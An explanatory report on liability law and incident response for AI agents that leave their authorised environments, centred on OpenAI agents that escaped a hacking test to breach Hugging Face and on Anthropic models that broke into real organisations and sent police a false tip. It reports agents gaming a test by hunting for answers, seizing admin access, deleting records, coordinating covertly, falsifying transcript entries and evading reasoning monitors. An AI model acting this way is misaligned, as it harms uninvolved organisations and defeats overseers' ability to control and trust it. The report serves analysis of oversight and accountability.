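# Legal liability and incident response for AI systems that leave their authorised environment

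## What counts as leaving a sanctioned environment, and how liability and incident response work

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, buy goods and probe computer systems for weaknesses. An agent normally stays within the limits people set for it, but not always. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

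Two established tools, liability law and incident response, apply to such events. Liability law makes those responsible for a harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Incident response is the set of procedures an organisation uses to detect, contain, report, investigate and recover from an incident. Both developed around human wrongdoers and ordinary software, and they depend on conditions that an AI agent can disrupt.

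A model's developer is the organisation that trains it. The operator is whoever runs the system for some purpose (the "deployer" in European Union law). A developer that tests its own model is both.

### The sanctioned environment and four ways of leaving it

The sanctioned environment of an AI system consists of the computers, networks, accounts and tasks that the people responsible for it have authorised it to use. What a system is authorised to do often differs from what it is able to do. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) uses "permissions" for the authorisations and "affordances" for the resources and opportunities within the system's reach. For example, an agent that holds the password to a customer database can open the database even if its task is to update a web page. The paper therefore advises operators to grant only the minimum access a task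 requires, an old rule of computer security called least privilege.

The boundary is often vague. Gabison and Xian point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) that writing instructions in advance for every situation would be impractical. People may therefore disagree afterwards about whether an agent was still doing its job.

An escape is any action by an AI system outside its sanctioned environment, whatever the cause or motive. Some developers use the word more narrowly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves "sandbox escape" for cases where a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated computing environment that should keep a system under test away from other networks. It has a separate category for cases where someone set up the sandbox wrongly and left a way out. The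 two look much the same to the company whose server the system enters. An outsider can also cause an escape by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the system reads.

The simplest case is an agent that exceeds its permissions on a system it is allowed to use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with authorised remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes outside its task and left the machine unusable.

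An agent may also reach outside systems during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, by mistake, and in three incidents the models entered the systems of real organisations.

An agent can also leave its sanctioned environment by running on computers its operator does not control. For example, it might copy itself to a rented server and keep working there after the operator switches off the original. In the Anthropic incidents, by contrast, the models kept running where Anthropic had put them, and ending the test would have stopped them. But *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the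 research institute RAND, lists autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have seen in advanced models.

Last, an AI system may act beyond anyone's control, which is the usual meaning of "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a group of AI systems that compete for resources so fast that they drain energy supplies or financial markets before people can intervene. Stix and colleagues found no agreement among existing definitions. They quote one with a lower threshold, from a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers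 or operators. Read literally, that definition could cover the case of the user's broken computer.

### Liability before and after a harm

Liability for accidents falls mostly under tort law, the branch of civil law that lets an injured party sue for compensation. If a court finds for the victim, it orders the defendant to pay damages, which moves the loss from the victim to the party responsible. Liability also gives potential injurers an incentive to take care before any harm occurs, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. For example, a developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins will buy better isolation as long as it costs less than the damages the developer expects to avoid.

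Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The injury must be "legally cognizable" (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*), meaning the kind for which courts grant a remedy. Gabison and Xian apply these ideas to AI agents. Someone who delegates work can be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent without proper checks (negligent selection) or for failing to monitor and control it afterwards (negligent supervision). An operator that never looked at its agent's logs could face a negligent supervision claim.

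Under vicarious liability, employers are also liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer was not careless. It is uncertain how far this applies to software. Legal agency requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian doubt that a language model can agree in the required sense.

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm must pay for it, however careful they were. A prominent example in the United States is product liability, which holds sellers responsible for defective goods. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally needs to prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. AI escapes don't fit these requirements neatly. Software resembles a product in some respects and a service in others, and courts usually judge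 services by the standard of negligence. Also, a model that escapes during its developer's own tests has not yet been sold.

The state can act through public nuisance suits, civil penalties and criminal prosecution. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or a river, and a state can sue to end it. A civil penalty is a sum that a person or company owes the state for breaking a statute, often whether or not anyone was harmed. Criminal intent is the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for most serious crimes, for example knowing that one has no permission to enter a computer. This requirement is difficult to apply when a program carried out the intrusion.

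### The stages of incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a general guide to responding to computer security incidents. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition of "incident" that covers both break-ins and violations of an organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies. An agent can therefore cause an incident just by overstepping its permissions on its operator's machine. When the previous edition came out in 2012, most responses were over within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Incident response falls roughly into seven stages, which overlap in practice.

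Monitoring means continuously watching networks, machines, software and staff activity for signs of trouble. For AI agents, the most useful signs are in the agent's own records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators store, by default, complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning and tool use, with timestamps and identifiers. Somebody also needs the right to keep and read these logs, which is not guaranteed. In 2025, for example, both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored no data by default.

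Detection occurs when a person or program recognises that the signs amount to an incident and declares one. It requires written criteria for what counts as an incident, and staff or software that can pick out the real alarms from many false ones. The detection lag is the time from the start of an escape until the responsible party recognises it. Anthropic's lag reached about three months, because the earliest of its incidents dated from April 2026 and the company identified them on 24 July. Waiting for certainty is risky because, as Nelson and colleagues observe, the signs of an intrusion may be more obvious later, when the damage may also be much larger.

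In triage, staff check that a reported incident is real, estimate how bad it is and decide what to deal with first. Nelson and colleagues want every organisation to have a channel for outside reports. In one of their examples, which closely fits an escaped agent, a caller complains that one of the organisation's systems is attacking the caller's system. Whoever takes that call needs quick access to the agent's logs to check the story, and the authority to alert senior staff directly.

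Containment keeps the incident from spreading. Authority matters more at this stage than at any other, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to write down in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. With AI, the power to act is often split. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the operator can disable the application in which an agent runs, while the model provider can revoke access to the model or restrict what the agent can do. Software can take the first step without waiting for either. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks an attempt to break out of a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

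Responders sometimes have reason to wait before cutting off an intruder, because investigators may learn more by watching it, though Nelson and colleagues warn that the delay can let it reach further systems. After stopping the activity, responders still have to remove whatever the intruder left behind, such as malicious code or stolen passwords that still work. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that when an AI system resists control, lifting the containment measures brings back the original situation if the threat itself survives.

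Notification means formally telling the people affected, the regulators and in some cases the police. The organisation needs logs that show whom the agent reached, lawyers who know what the law requires, and a designated person with authority to contact them. Notification can be harder after an escape than after an ordinary data breach, because the victims may be strangers rather than customers. Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July 2026. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, and three days later it was still trying to reach the third.

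An investigation establishes what happened and why, which for an agent means reconstructing a long chain of steps. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators may also have to rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions. The model's written reasoning helps, but it does not always reflect how the model arrived at its actions. If the case may end in court, someone must also be able to show that no one has altered the records.

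All of this depends on the logs still existing. The EU's AI Act requires the logs it covers to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) objects that a slow compromise may be discovered only after that. Shorter periods are common. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If an escape went unnoticed for three months, a log kept for that long would no longer show how it began.

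Recovery returns systems to normal operation. Staff restore data from clean backups, change passwords, confirm that the restored systems work and are free of tampering, and declare the incident over once criteria agreed in advance are met. After an intrusion into someone else's network, the victim does most of this work and has to learn from the operator what the agent accessed or changed.

### What each tool depends on

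Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that liability deters injurers less when they may escape suit or may be unable to pay in full. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call these the disappearing-defendant and judgment-proof problems; a judgment-proof company is one that cannot pay the damages it would owe. The plaintiff must also have suffered an injury of the right kind, so liability depends on three conditions: a harm that the law recognises, a defendant whom the victim can trace, and assets to pay with. The first may be missing even after a serious intrusion. For example, a company could struggle to show a loss if an agent read its files but did not alter them.

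Where these conditions fail, the usual alternative is regulation, which sets safety requirements in advance. However, a regulator may know less about a risk than the firm that creates it. Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on this difference in knowledge, administrative costs, and the chances that the firm would escape suit or be unable to pay for the harm.

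Incident response needs timely detection and someone with both the practical means and the legal authority to shut the system down. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, and they found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

Liability and incident response rely on much the same evidence. The logs that let responders stop an agent also connect the harm to a defendant. The operator who holds those logs may be the party the victim wants to sue.

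The same four questions can be asked about any escape, lawsuit or statute: whether there is a recognised harm, whether a defendant can be traced and has money, whether the escape is detected early, and whether anyone can intervene. The answers depend on the kind of escape. If a user's own agent wrecks their computer, the user will notice soon and can shut the agent down, but they set it loose themselves and would have to show that the developer was at fault. If a test at a large developer spills over into a stranger's servers, the defendant is identifiable and probably solvent. However, the stranger may never find out, and the developer can stop its agent but has no authority over the machines the agent entered. If an agent runs on computers outside its operator's control, the victim may have nobody to sue and the operator may be unable to shut the agent down. Once a system is beyond everyone's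 control, by definition nobody can intervene, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay.

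## The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face both published detailed accounts of the July 2026 intrusion, so readers can compare how each company's incident-response team handled it.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a research model for internal use only. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must find a security flaw and build a working attack on it. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet.

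The agents left the sandbox to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Agents that were stuck on these tasks probed their environment for another way to succeed, and they did so more often the longer OpenAI let them work. In several runs, they looked for the solutions on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the research model had earned rewards for similar shortcuts during training, which reinforced the behaviour.

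### From the first warning to public disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet through an internal OpenAI service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
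| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover the compromise and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who caused it. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. Responders begin stopping the test. |
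| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and widens the containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI goes public. |

OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its detailed chronology shows that responders began ending test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. On 20 July, they blocked new runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut most of the research environment's network access. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down every run involving the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

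### How long detection took

The detection lag depends on which events mark its start and its end.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access through the service, 26 May | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 55 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | Alert on OpenAI's systems, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 9 days |
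| End of the intrusion, 13 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, 20 July | 7 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recorded action there, 13 July | 2.4 days |

The fairest figure for how long the July escape went undetected is probably eleven and a half days, from 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when agents reached an outside website, to the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, staff linked the trouble to the cybersecurity tests on the 19th but learned only on the 20th that Hugging Face's breach was the same incident. News reports give figures for other intervals. Fortune's (2026) figure of a week matches the gap between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* counts from the break-in to OpenAI's confirmation.

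By any of these measures, OpenAI noticed too late to help. It could have ended the intrusion by stopping the test, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before the alert.

The alert concerned agents in other runs that had taken over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and told Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Without the incident on 19 July, OpenAI might not have learned of the break-in until Hugging Face followed up that server name.

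Reuters had reported much of this delay in July, relying on unnamed sources. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays Reuters' account that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time the two companies spoke. Reuters could not establish what led OpenAI's staff to check their logs. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.

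OpenAI's later report confirms the main point but differs on some details. For example, Reuters wrote that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July, whereas OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. That enquiry makes it unlikely that OpenAI knew of its role on 16 July, the date given in FOX Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

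### Hugging Face's response and the damage

Hugging Face ended the intrusion about two and a half days after it began, but accounts differ on when the company detected it. Tom's Hardware cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company stopped the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the agents got in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which makes Monday 13 July more likely.

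Hugging Face published a forensic account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the technology firm noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). According to noze, several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but the warnings were rated too low in severity and nobody connected them in time. The first warnings may therefore date from the weekend, while staff may have recognised the attack only on Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

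Hugging Face also had alarms that nobody escalated, but it lost only days to the failure, while OpenAI's went on for weeks. Hugging Face had the harder task because it was looking for an unknown intruder in the traffic of a public platform. OpenAI knew which agents it was running and what tasks it had given them, and it kept records of their reasoning.

After recognising the attack, Hugging Face closed the flaws that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the forensic summary, which covers about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count starts two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on a third party's system.

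That reconstruction depended on luck. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the third-party system the agents had used as a base.

Commercial AI models were little help with the analysis because their safety filters, which could not distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), on its own machines. The company says that this let it finish in hours what would usually take days, and that the stolen credentials stayed in-house. Few victims have the hardware or staff to do the same at short notice.

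The agents gained far more access than they used. OpenAI reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained administrator-level access to some of its systems, collected credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging service, and downloaded four private code repositories. However, Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test and its solutions. They also read some search query records. Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages.

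Hugging Face staff also saw some restraint in the agents' behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the forensic account, told Fortune (2026) that each time an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it chose a setting that only simulated the result. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. That is reassuring about this incident, but Hugging Face could not have relied on it during the attack.

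The two companies' accounts don't fully match. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its source code, according to noze. According to OpenAI's report, an agent modified a private repository on 13 July and proposed a code change, which was closed and never took effect. A review of what remained in the repositories could have missed a change that no longer existed. If so, Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to understand the full extent of the breach.

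Much of Hugging Face's loss therefore seems to be the cost of responding: rebuilt machines, new credentials, outside specialists and staff time. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

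### The warnings OpenAI did not act on

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had evidence on at least three occasions before the break-in.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent getting disallowed internet access and exchanging messages with other agents. OpenAI doesn't name the team in its report or say whom the team told. The information evidently did not reach the leaders responsible for incident detection and response, who almost six weeks later still did not understand that agents in separate runs were communicating, or why it mattered.

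OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. This is plausible. Models often cheat on tasks in training, so a researcher who sees an agent go online for an answer may treat it as a flaw in the training setup, while a security engineer would treat it as a breach. Nobody seems to have been responsible for deciding how to classify the behaviour.

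On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security staff that an agent was scanning the internal network. The responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the internal service to communicate and to reach other systems. By then, agents had held administrator control of the service for at least several hours. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the nature of the test may have misled them. ExploitGym requires agents to attack software, so tracing an attack to it could look like an explanation of the alert. The important question was whether the agents were attacking their assigned target. It is also unclear who could have overruled the advice. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a test in such cases, which suggests that its staff had no firm rule at the time.

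On 5 July responders found much stronger evidence, including an unauthorised account, that someone had taken over the service at administrator level. They took the service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known routes. On 6 July they told the service's maker about the flaw. As a response to a software vulnerability, this was quick and competent.

OpenAI then restarted the tests. It had repaired the service but had not changed the models, and the research model had undergone training while agents could get online through that service. OpenAI's chronology also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting containment while the threat remains applies well to the decision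 to restart.

The agents found a different flaw that nobody had known about, so a careful check of the old one would not have caught it, but a longer pause might have. The responders knew that agents had seized control of an internal service. Someone who also knew about the unauthorised internet access in May would have had good reason to keep the tests off until the sandbox could withstand another attempt.

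Nobody at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing from 8 to 13 July, so nobody there could decide how to respond. Four people familiar with the company's testing told Reuters that it often runs several evaluations at once, which produces too much data for employees to watch each system in real time.

OpenAI had another opportunity on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had dealt with agents that took over one of its own services, so it would have been natural to check whether those agents had also gone beyond that service. OpenAI instead approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

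Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. Some of them had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had not removed this material because it did not yet know about the July compromise.

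### What OpenAI promised to change

The technical report ends with a plan for network isolation, monitoring, model training and incident response. Many of the measures address a specific failure.

The measure relevant to the events of May is a new protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says it is writing a list of triggers, graded by severity, which will include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The protocol will cover what employees notice as well as automated alerts, so a team that saw an agent online without permission would know where to report it. Each type of incident will have named teams that must take part in the response.

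OpenAI now has a different rule for decisions like the one on 27 June. If its monitors page the safety, security and research teams, and the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would therefore need a reason to let a test continue. But the rule covers alerts from software that reads the models' written reasoning and actions, whereas the June alert came from a network tool. Responders could also again dismiss an alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test. The rule will work only if OpenAI's criteria state that an alert about a real attack on the wrong target is never a false alarm.

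OpenAI also intends to decide who may approve restoring a system after an incident. This is relevant to the restart of 7 July, particularly if the people who understand the models' behaviour take part in the decision with those who repaired the service.

To address what happened from 8 to 13 July, OpenAI is relying mainly on broader monitoring. It used to monitor its models' reasoning mostly when they worked as internal coding assistants. It is now extending this to training and test runs, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If someone had then stopped the test, the break-in would probably not have happened. The agents would still have escaped, but for around two days instead of eleven. However, this is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company already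 understood the incident when it improved the monitor.

Because the shutdown on 19 July was slow, OpenAI's measures also include a tool that can halt all tests of a given type across the company. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if paged staff do not answer.

The plan has no clear remedy for the mistake of 17 July. OpenAI will decide in advance who coordinates notices to affected parties, but that helps only once it knows it has affected someone. It could also require staff to check their own test logs whenever another company reports an intrusion by AI agents. This would take little effort and could have saved several days in this case.

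### Evidence since the incident

OpenAI said it blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, moved research workloads into more strongly isolated sandboxes, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. When the report came out in late August, the company described the shutdown tool, the automatic stop and the severity criteria as still in development.

There is little later evidence about the new controls. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models because of the incident. By then OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Agents running a model from the same family, with different final training, had taken part in the 19 July activity, so OpenAI needs the new controls more than it did in July. The outside inquiry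 has not verified them, because Redwood Research, which carried it out with the evaluator METR, left OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies out of its scope.

The clean-up outside OpenAI was also incomplete. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that outside investigators found more than 80,000 pieces of attack data, including Hugging Face access keys, that agents had left on public websites. The data had been there for over two months. The investigators told Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI three days later. Hugging Face confirmed that it had revoked the keys in July and already held copies of the material, but it had not known about these public links. Three of the investigators work at the startup Parse and began looking into the matter after learning on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use Parse's product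 in June.

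## Who investigates an escape: Anthropic's self-reviews and the outside inquiry at OpenAI

After an escape, the company that ran the agent holds most of the evidence. It has the logs, knows what it told the agent to do and can run the same model again. Anthropic investigated its own agents' escapes and published the results. OpenAI also investigated itself, but let three outside researchers examine part of its records.

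### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it halted all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

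In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

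The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers. It left the test environments, which Irregular provided, connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. On 31 August, it added that its monitoring programme had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For most of them, Anthropic had only run automated reviews afterwards, on a sample of transcripts (the records of each run).

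In its July search, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant runs quickly, and the agent overlooked some of them. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The overlooked runs included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

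In its September report, Anthropic also corrected its July report, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. Its researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models explained away inconvenient evidence and behaved recklessly. The company had also been somewhat reassured by the research model's decision to stop, but in most of the reruns that model continued attacking.

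The account of the damage also changed. According to the September report, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July report does not mention any deletion. The difference matters to the victim because deleted records are a loss it can show in court.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these corrections, but that is a lot of corrections for six weeks. The largest, the discovery of a fourth break-in, came about because outsiders were going to see the transcripts. The prospect of an outside review can evidently improve an internal one.

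A further weakness is that Claude did much of the searching. When Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a run, the software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The large scan did find all four known incidents, but Anthropic can't easily tell from its own review whether the scan missed another for the same reason.

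### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes further, less serious cases. Claude ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that sites had restricted and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

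In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through a test in which it had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form, posing as a possible witness who had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model therefore followed most of its written instructions, and it is debatable whether a false tip counts as "destructive". The bigger mistake was relying on a list of prohibitions when sending an agent to random live websites,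 since nobody can foresee what every form is for.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic, on Wednesday 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

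Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, although in July it had contacted the victims of much worse intrusions within three days.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
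|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during security tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still unreached on 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

The tip also predated the scan of 481 million transcripts. The scan either did not cover that run, missed the tip, or ranked it below the break-ins. A search for serious intrusions can easily miss a false statement to the police, because making one requires no hacking.

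Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic will restore access after it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The suspension is a strong measure, though Anthropic itself will decide when to lift it.

The October report names none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but the Philadelphia case is easier to assess than the others because the police gave their own account, including that the tip only reached a spam folder. When a victim stays anonymous, the public has only Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal.

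### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their access to OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

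OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test's design had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise extended, how OpenAI had investigated it and whether the planned fixes would help. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement.

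The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use that model either. OpenAI first gave the investigators transcripts of about 285 runs that it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

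Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had falsified some entries. All the falsified entries the team found were small experiments, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

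In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admit that these concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

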